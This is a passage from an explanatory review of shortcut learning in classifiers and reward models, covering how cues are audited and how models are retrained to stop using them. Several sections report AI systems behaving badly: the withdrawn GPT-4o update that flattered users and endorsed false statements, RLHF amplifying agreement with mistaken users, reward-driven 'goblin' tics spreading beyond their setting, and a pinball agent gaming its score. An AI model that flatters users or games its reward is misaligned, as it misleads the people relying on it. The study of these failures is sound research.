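| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The researchers reduced several other biases by finding the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to a cue, such as length, and removing it. But they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions this way without also reducing agreement with right ones or making some other trade-off.

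A reward model's preference for a surface feature is a bias only if people don't share it. To compare reward models with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. For structure, they disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked structure too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. Across all features, they disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

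### How training amplifies agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In tests before the release, a small group of users had seemed to like the new version.

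Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will increase this kind of agreement. Suppose that a user states something false and that 30% of the starting model's answers agree. If the rewards for agreeing and correcting answers have the same normal spread but agreeing ones score δ higher on average, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>δ/β</sup>. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.25:

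odds = (0.3/0.7) × e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3.17, so probability ≈ 76%.

If correcting answers scored 0.5 higher instead, the same training would reduce agreement to about 5%. So RLHF increases agreement only where the reward model already gives agreeing answers higher scores.

For best-of-*n*, the change in the rate of agreement is exactly

*n* Cov(*A*, *U*<sup>*n*−1</sup>),

where *A* is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. As *n* grows, *U*<sup>*n*−1</sup> becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring answers. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can then matter more than the average.

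Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Increasing *n* in best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

The researchers trace the bias to the people who compare the answers. They suggest the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They had not tested this, but it fits the GPT-4o case, where users rated replies to their own messages.

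### The goblins

A reward can also favour something nobody would think to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, though this did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found the increase while checking complaints that the model was too familiar, because a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the words to be included.

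The habit was more obvious in GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The personality's instructions to use playful language explained some of the difference.

The rest seemed to come from training. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words and checked how each reward signal had scored them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Creature words were a cue for playfulness, and the reward encouraged the model to add them.

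OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. With the Nerdy instructions, the model was doing what its reward favoured, as in specification gaming, but the habit had also spread to conversations where that reward did not apply.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

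OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its outputs mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4's did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

### What happens when developers remove one cue

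The goblins were easy to recognise once someone looked, but most cues are correlated with others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one cue can make a policy rely more on the others it is correlated with.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose that a reward includes bonuses of 0.5 for each standard deviation of length and of expressed confidence, and that the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.6. If both features are normally distributed and β is 1, training shifts the average of each by its own bonus plus the correlation times the other's bonus:

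- with both bonuses, confidence rises by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2
- with the length bonus removed, confidence rises by 0.5

The reward for confidence is the same with or without the length bonus, but the bonus had limited the rise in confidence. If longer answers had tended to be more confident (a correlation of +0.6), removing the bonus would have reduced the rise from 0.8 to 0.5.

To test this in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They tried three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

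| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, training did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. The shift towards confidence may not be why accuracy fell, since shorter answers might leave out reasoning that helps the model get the facts right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

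The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy is hard to predict because studies have found different relationships between response length and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, longer responses scored as slightly more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.178. But for prompts that invited praise, the correlation was −0.163, because the most flattering answers were short and effusive.

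Ordinary tests can miss a substitution because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the policy later writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the collection. In their proof, changing only the starting policy is enough to produce all three outcomes with the same collection and reward model.

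They also re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. But a policy's answers are compared with its other answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the adjusted scores from the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers. For three of these models, this bias was larger than the original one.

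Developers can detect a substitution by training a policy on the corrected reward, or using best-of-*n*, and then measuring both the quality of its answers and any change in other cues. None of the 30 published studies that the researchers surveyed reported enough to show that a correction worked without side effects. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the studies found better results from the policy but didn't measure enough of the other cues to rule out side effects.

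### Causal and counterfactual reward models

Several methods are designed to avoid correcting cues one by one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that penalises many cues together, but developers still have to list them. Newer methods aim to separate the reasons for a preference from the features that merely accompany it.

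*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to recover people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation so that this predictor fails. Policies trained with this reward model got 74.0% of maths problems right, compared with 67.8% with a standard reward model and 72.5% with the best rival. On five other maths datasets, they scored 89.6%, compared with 83.1% and 88.5%.

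The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was uninformative, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after normal training, while the new model's was 1.7 points lower. They describe this as a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much simpler than agreement with a user's mistake.

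It is also unclear why the method should separate causes from cues, because training pushes everything that predicts people's choices into the part that determines the reward, and misleading cues predict those choices too. Limiting how much information that part can hold may discourage some cues, but the labels don't show which ones to drop.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses *counterfactuals*, versions of the preferred answer with the same content but plainer formatting, wording or tone. If such a change greatly alters the reward model's preference, that pair of answers gets less weight in training. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the smaller model only reached chance. The weights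 had to be updated during training, because accuracy fell to 38.5% when the researchers calculated them only once, at the start.

Another approach is to check whether an answer addresses its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, 2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and favour answers that make this easy. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder scored an original answer above a version rewritten in a different style 87.7% of the time, but was near chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It can also score a refusal of a harmful request as off topic, so the researchers don't use its score when it strongly conflicts with the human label.

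The maths results from Yang and colleagues are the strongest of these by the standard that Lamparth and colleagues propose, because they measure whether a trained policy gives correct answers. Lu and colleagues used best-of-*n* and found that their reward model selected shorter answers that also won more comparisons after an adjustment for length. Liu and colleagues report gains on fixed pairs of answers, so a policy trained on their reward model could still find another cue to exploit.

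## How can one find out which features a model relies on?

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which features a classifier uses, because a shortcut also works on test data from the same source as the training data. The choice of another method depends mainly on whether auditors already suspect a particular cue. If they do, they can test for it directly; otherwise they have to search for it first, which is much less reliable.

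### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest test requires only a label for the suspected cue in each test example. The auditor separates the examples where the cue matches the target from those where it doesn't, and compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. In the two-feature model, the best rule was right 96.0% of the time overall, but 99.3% of the time when the cue matched and only 31.8% when it didn't. A rule that ignored the cue would score 84.1% on both groups.

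The worst group is usually small, which makes its accuracy hard to measure. A test set of 1,000 examples would contain about 50 in which the cue is wrong, so the 31.8% would have a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. A test set of 100 would contain only about five, and the standard error would be 21 points. Delzer and Bender (2026) had this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares methods for correcting image classifiers when data is scarce and the cue is very strong. They had too few examples in which the cue was wrong to choose reliably between corrected models.

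Often nobody has labelled the cue. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to find the exceptions, the training examples where the cue doesn't match the target, by running each example through the trained model twice. Retraining with more weight on the examples it found brought most of the benefit of true group labels, so the method must have found many of the true exceptions.

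A performance gap between groups doesn't prove that the model uses the cue, because one group may be harder to classify. For example, collapsed lungs without a drain may be harder to detect than those with one.

### Changing only the cue

A *counterfactual test* avoids this problem by changing only the cue in an example. If the model's answer changes, that answer depended on the cue. In the two-feature model, reversing the cue changes the best rule's answer in 67.5% of cases. This equals the gap between 99.3% and 31.8%, because the core feature is equally noisy in both groups. With real data the two figures can differ, and the counterfactual test is the better measure of reliance.

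Changing only one property of a text is much harder than pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a car. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) examined the use of a language model to make such edits for testing a reward model. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, although it was instructed to change nothing else. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

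Their solution was to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives

effect of the vowel = *R*(second rewrite) − *R*(first rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0,

which is almost certainly right. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are about the same in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the property under test.

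When Reber and colleagues applied this to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. Some of the reported preference for long answers may therefore come from other differences between the answers. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without "goblin" has the same weakness, since those answers could also have differed in other ways.

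### Test data that breaks the correlation

Auditors can also collect or build examples in which the cue no longer predicts the target, such as the HANS sentence pairs or CoinRun levels with the coin moved. Testing the model on these examples measures how badly it fails when the correlation disappears, and doesn't require editing each example. But new data often differs in several ways at once, as the pictures from new camera-trap sites did.

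A good test score shows only that the model does not rely on cues that no longer predict the target in the test data. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains used to treat them can still score well on X-rays from a new hospital, because treated patients there also have chest drains.

### Heat maps

A *heat map* colours each part of an image according to how much it contributed to a decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which is how much the score *S* for a class would change if the pixel *x* changed slightly. The auditor doesn't need to suspect anything in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps on a network that played a pinball video game better than people do, and noticed that it ignored the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch forever.

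But a heat map can look sensible without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and made the maps again. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any learning. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test and a second one, which used networks trained on shuffled labels.

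Even a map that reflects the network's weights may not reveal an unknown cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some networks to rely on a planted cue and confirmed that others did not. When a network relied on the tag or stripes, the maps usually highlighted them in images that contained them, but none of the four methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it. Maps of images without the cue gave no clear warning, since there was no cue to highlight.

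The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps. It was still 3 when people with heat maps had been told which cues to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues.

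### Searching for patterns across many examples

Checking heat maps one by one is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which makes a heat map for every image in a class and automatically groups similar maps. A person then inspects the groups. For the horse classifier that used source tags, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed reliance on the padding around aeroplane images, which the researchers had missed when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

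*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score to SpRAy for how clearly the groups separate, so that a program can flag the most suspicious classes. But Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or exceptions were very rare, and the latter is when a shortcut is most likely to go unnoticed.

Another approach is to group the model's mistakes. *Slice discovery* programs such as *Domino* (2022) look for sets of similar examples on which a model does badly. A person then has to work out what the examples have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student looked at groups of 20 pictures and described where the model seemed to fail. The researchers then checked the model's accuracy on other pictures that matched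 each description. They counted a description as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object.

Of the descriptions that could be checked, 73% were correct with Domino, compared with 49% with a rival program called PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. A description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The programs pick out failures, so a group might contain twenty pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even if it handles most such pictures well. The three students who saw each group all described it the same way only a quarter of the time.

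### Concepts inside the network

Auditors can also look for recognisable concepts in a network's internal activations. In a method called TCAV, they collect examples of a concept, such as striped images, and find the direction in the activations that distinguishes them from other images. They then measure whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a class. In the 2022 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but missed the blur. It was also the only method that led people to reject the bad dog-breed classifiers (median 2), and only after a warning about possible cues. When the researchers tested only the ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish a network that relied on the tag from one that didn't.

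*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests methods that explain models in terms of concepts by training classifiers with planted shortcuts of increasing strength. Its own method gave real concepts less importance as the classifiers came to rely on the shortcut. These importance scores correlated with accuracy on shortcut-free pictures, at 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. None of the three versions of a rival method tracked the change reliably on both kinds of picture.

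Some cues have no concept that a person could name. Networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even though people can't see it there, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They compare heat maps from three networks. One is the network under audit, another learned the same task from data in which sex did not predict the diagnosis, and the last learned to predict sex. After removing whatever the second network's map explains, they calculate

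ρ = corr(rest of the audited map, rest of the sex map).

A high value suggests that the audited network uses the parts of an image that show signs of sex. This original version gives one result for a whole dataset, which can hide patterns that occur in only some images.

Achara and colleagues (2026) make a map for each image and group the maps. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, the shortcut patterns were mostly around the breasts and below the lungs. The groups also helped find errors, since the fifth of images judged riskiest by group contained far more than a fifth of the mistakes.

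To see whether the marked regions mattered, the researchers covered them. On X-rays, this usually narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, by up to 11.8 percentage points. On tissue slides, it widened the gap by 4 to 10 points, perhaps because the cue was in the staining and texture of the whole slide. Covering part of an image can also confuse a network that has never seen covered images. The researchers warn that their maps are not proof of what causes a decision.

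### Automatic searches that name the cue

Some newer tools try to describe the cue in words. *UNMASK* does this for text classifiers and then tests whether the model uses what it finds:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.
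3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the edits.
4. If the classifier becomes significantly less confident in the label that the pattern predicts, the pattern counts as used.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, used six. These patterns included shared words and negation, which researchers had already found by hand. Removing the pattern "more than two shared words" lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points. But an edit can remove several patterns at once, so each pattern's own effect may be smaller. The method also can't find a cue that nobody could express as a short program, such as a writer's style.

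Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a similar tool for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained five classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. To see which classifiers had learned the shortcut, they tested each on recordings with and without the second sound, keeping the recordings of all other classes the same.

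The tool silences short stretches of a recording to find the parts that affect the decision. Six audio-language models describe those parts, and a language model picks out recurring sounds. It keeps a sound if at least three of the six models mention it. Each score in the table is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing would give 50%.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the accompanying sound | Score without it | What the tool reported |
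|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The tool clearly named three of the cues but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". It never reported an accompanying sound for the dog classifier or for five others trained on recordings without these pairings, so Bolaños and colleagues count no false alarms. But it did report "beep" and "explosion" for applause in one of those five. An auditor who didn't know which classifiers had learned a shortcut would have to investigate such reports too.

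*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for classifiers that combine images and text. The method estimates how much each decision depended on the image and how much on the text, then flags unusual cases. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text ones, with no false alarms. The trial was small, with at most 15 inputs in each group.

### Present, represented or used

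These methods can establish three different things about a cue, which people often confuse. The cue may be *present* in the data, meaning it predicts the label. The network may *represent* it, meaning one can tell from the activations whether the cue is there. Or the decision may *use* it, so that changing the cue changes the answer.

A model can ignore a cue that is present in its training data. Three of the patterns that *UNMASK* found in MNLI influenced BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data. A fourth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, but the test did not show that either model used it. That result is less clear, because removing the pattern still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 percentage points on average. The pattern is rare,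 so the test may have had too few examples.

The same tool found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the preference judgements in the safety part of RewardBench2, a test for reward models. This analysis did not include a reward model, so it shows only that the cue is present in the data.

A model can also represent a feature without using it. BERT represents the difference between subjects and objects, yet that difference didn't affect its answers when they were swapped in HANS examples. A probe for the background in a bird classifier could succeed even if the background had no effect on the classifier's answer, and the probe might have learned some other cue, as many lie detectors did. To show that the classifier uses the background, an auditor has to change the background in the picture, or its representation in the activations, and see whether the answer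 changes.

### Cues that never come apart from the target

If a cue accompanies the target in all of an auditor's examples, no exceptions exist to form a worst group, and slice discovery has no resulting mistakes to find. A heat map might still expose a tag in the corner of a picture, because a person can see that the tag isn't part of the horse. But in the stars and moons experiment, a heat map that highlighted the star would look much the same whether the network was using the star's shape or its position.

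To tell these apart, someone has to create an example that the data lacks. Moving one star would have been enough. SpamAssassin's developers could have exposed the flaw in their date rule in 2009 by dating an ordinary message 2010, but they would first have had to suspect the date. Doctors could not ethically have treated asthmatics with pneumonia at home to create the missing examples.

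## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Once developers know that a model relies on a cue, they can try to train it not to. Retraining on newer data, as with a spam filter, helps only after the cue has started to fail. Researchers have designed other methods to work before that happens, but nearly all need information that the ordinary labels don't contain, and many reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

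### The Waterbirds test

The usual yardstick for these methods is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs of birds and pasted the birds onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the training set contains 4,795 pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
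|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images in the Waterbirds dataset. In *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land.

Researchers report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy for each method. They weight the average by each of the four groups' share of the training data, so it measures how well a classifier does when backgrounds predict the label as reliably as in training.

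### Rebalancing the groups

The most direct remedy is to make the cue uninformative. If developers know the background of every training picture, they can give the four groups equal influence. *Reweighting* shows pictures from rare groups to the network more often, so that each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. *Subsampling* discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest.

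In the two-feature model, balancing the groups reduces the cue's weight to zero. Accuracy where the cue is wrong then rises from 31.8% to 84.1%, but average accuracy falls from 96.0% to 84.1% as long as the cue remains as reliable as before. No method could avoid this loss, because the cue carried information that the core feature lacked. The loss is smaller on Waterbirds because the bird itself nearly always determines the label.

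Subsampling Waterbirds leaves only 224 pictures, yet it had the highest worst-group accuracy on this dataset, 89.1%, of the seven methods that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Its lead over the next best methods was within the margin of error. Training with subsampling was also about seven times faster than with group distributionally robust optimisation, the more elaborate method that Sagawa and colleagues had tested.

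*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> E<sub>g</sub>[ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*)],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E<sub>g</sub> for the average over group *g*. During training, the program keeps a number for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and lets groups with high numbers influence the network more.

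Group DRO does little if the network can memorise its training data. A network that fits every picture has almost no loss in any group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so there is almost nothing left to improve in the worst group. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with plain training, and both networks fitted the training set perfectly. When they penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent memorisation, group DRO rose to 84.6% and plain training fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit everything does best on average by getting the exceptions wrong. They raised group DRO to 90.5% by requiring a lower training loss on the smaller groups, where overfitting is worse.

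Reweighting sets each group's influence in advance, and it can do worse than plain training. On MNLI, where negation words are the cue for contradiction, reweighting's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for plain training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Methods that need fewer labels

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive, and impractical for some cues. *Just Train Twice* avoids this labelling by using a network's mistakes. Developers train a network briefly and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new network, counting each listed example several times.

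The method assumes that a network learns the cue before it learns or memorises the exceptions, so that its early mistakes are mostly exceptions. This was roughly true on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the list of early mistakes, and 87.5% of them were on the list. Worst-group accuracy was high when the brief training lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data, and dropped when it was much shorter or longer.

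*Last-layer retraining* assumes instead that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on data like Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on the grey ones, so it could recognise the birds even though the backgrounds usually overrode them.

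The remedy is to replace the network's final layer with a new one fitted on a small set of examples with balanced groups, while keeping the other layers fixed. The new layer is a logistic regression, which takes minutes to train.

This evidence conflicts with the strongest version of gradient starvation, in which the network never learns the core feature. But the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a second image. They could not recover the core feature well from the network when the digit always matched the label and the second image was a car or a truck, but they could when the digit matched the label in 99% of pictures or fewer, or when the second image was simpler.

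Retraining one layer can also have only a limited effect. When texture and shape conflict, image classifiers often go by texture. One classifier went by shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Retraining its last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised that share to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new layer and to 60.3% with the new network.

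### How large are the gains?

The table gives each paper's own figures for Waterbirds, with average accuracy before worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues report only the latter.

| Method | Pictures that need a background label | Plain training in the same paper | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% |
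| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Subsampling (Idrissi and colleagues) | Training and validation | – / 85.5% | – / 89.1% |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Validation only | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation only | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |

Where both figures are available, the methods lower average accuracy by two to four points and raise worst-group accuracy by 14 to 28 points. But the four teams' worst-group results for plain training range from 63.7% to 85.5%, although they all used the same kind of network. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy. With this tuning, plain training did as well as Just Train Twice, which scored 85.6% in their experiments. Much of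 a new method's apparent benefit can therefore come from careful tuning.

That tuning also needs group labels. Developers choose settings on a *validation set*, which is a set of examples held back from training. Every method in the table used a validation set with labelled backgrounds. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found drops of 10 to 24 points across the seven methods they tested, averaged over four datasets, and concluded that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training.

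A few labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 pictures, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Developers still have to know which cue to label, so none of these methods, tuned this way, protects against a cue that nobody has suspected.

### Selecting a smaller training set

Subsampling works because it uses group labels to decide which examples to discard. Developers also shrink training sets to save computing time, usually by scoring examples for difficulty and using the scores to choose which to keep. Exceptions to a cue tend to be difficult, so keeping the hardest examples might weaken the cue's correlation with the label without requiring group labels.

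*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten datasets, with five ways of scoring examples and five ways of choosing among them. Keeping difficult examples sometimes weakened the correlation between cue and label, but it did not reliably improve performance on the worst group. Scores based on a trained model's errors or uncertainty were the best at identifying exceptions to this correlation, which also makes them risky, because a developer who used them to keep the easiest examples would remove those exceptions. Average accuracy was particularly misleading for very small training sets. On Waterbirds, it stayed high as random subsets shrank, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

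### Comparing several environments

Instead of labelling the cue, developers can record where each example came from. If a cue is more reliable at one hospital than at another, the difference itself suggests that a model shouldn't rely on it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a training objective. The method, IRM for short, looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In its practical form, it minimises

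Σ<sub>e</sub> [*R*<sub>e</sub>(*f*) + λ (d*R*<sub>e</sub>(*w* *f*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)<sup>2</sup>],

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment *e*, *f* is the model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying every score by a constant would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is too confident or too cautious there.

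Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on coloured digits. The label said whether a digit was below five, but they made it wrong 25% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour should give log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39 in the first environment and ln 9 = 2.20 in the second, so no single level of confidence is right for both. A rule based on shape should give ln 3 = 1.10 in both, so it avoids the penalty.

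| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The remedy lowered accuracy in the training environments by nearly 17 points. Most of those points came from using colour, so any rule that ignored colour would lose them too.

Two environments were enough here, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that two are not always enough. They studied data in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while the relationship between *d* other features and the label varies by environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal rule only if there are more than *d* training environments. If it takes 100 numbers to describe a background's appearance, developers would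 need data from at least 101 places. With fewer, a rule that uses only the unwanted features can have a lower training loss than the ideal rule.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, without the linear assumption, some rules nearly satisfy the objective and behave almost ideally in training, but act like rules learned by plain training in environments that differ enough. If the correlations reverse, such a rule gets almost everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that training would find one of these rules.

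Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared algorithms designed for unfamiliar environments on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Carefully implemented plain training matched or beat the best results on all seven.

### When the cue always agrees with the target

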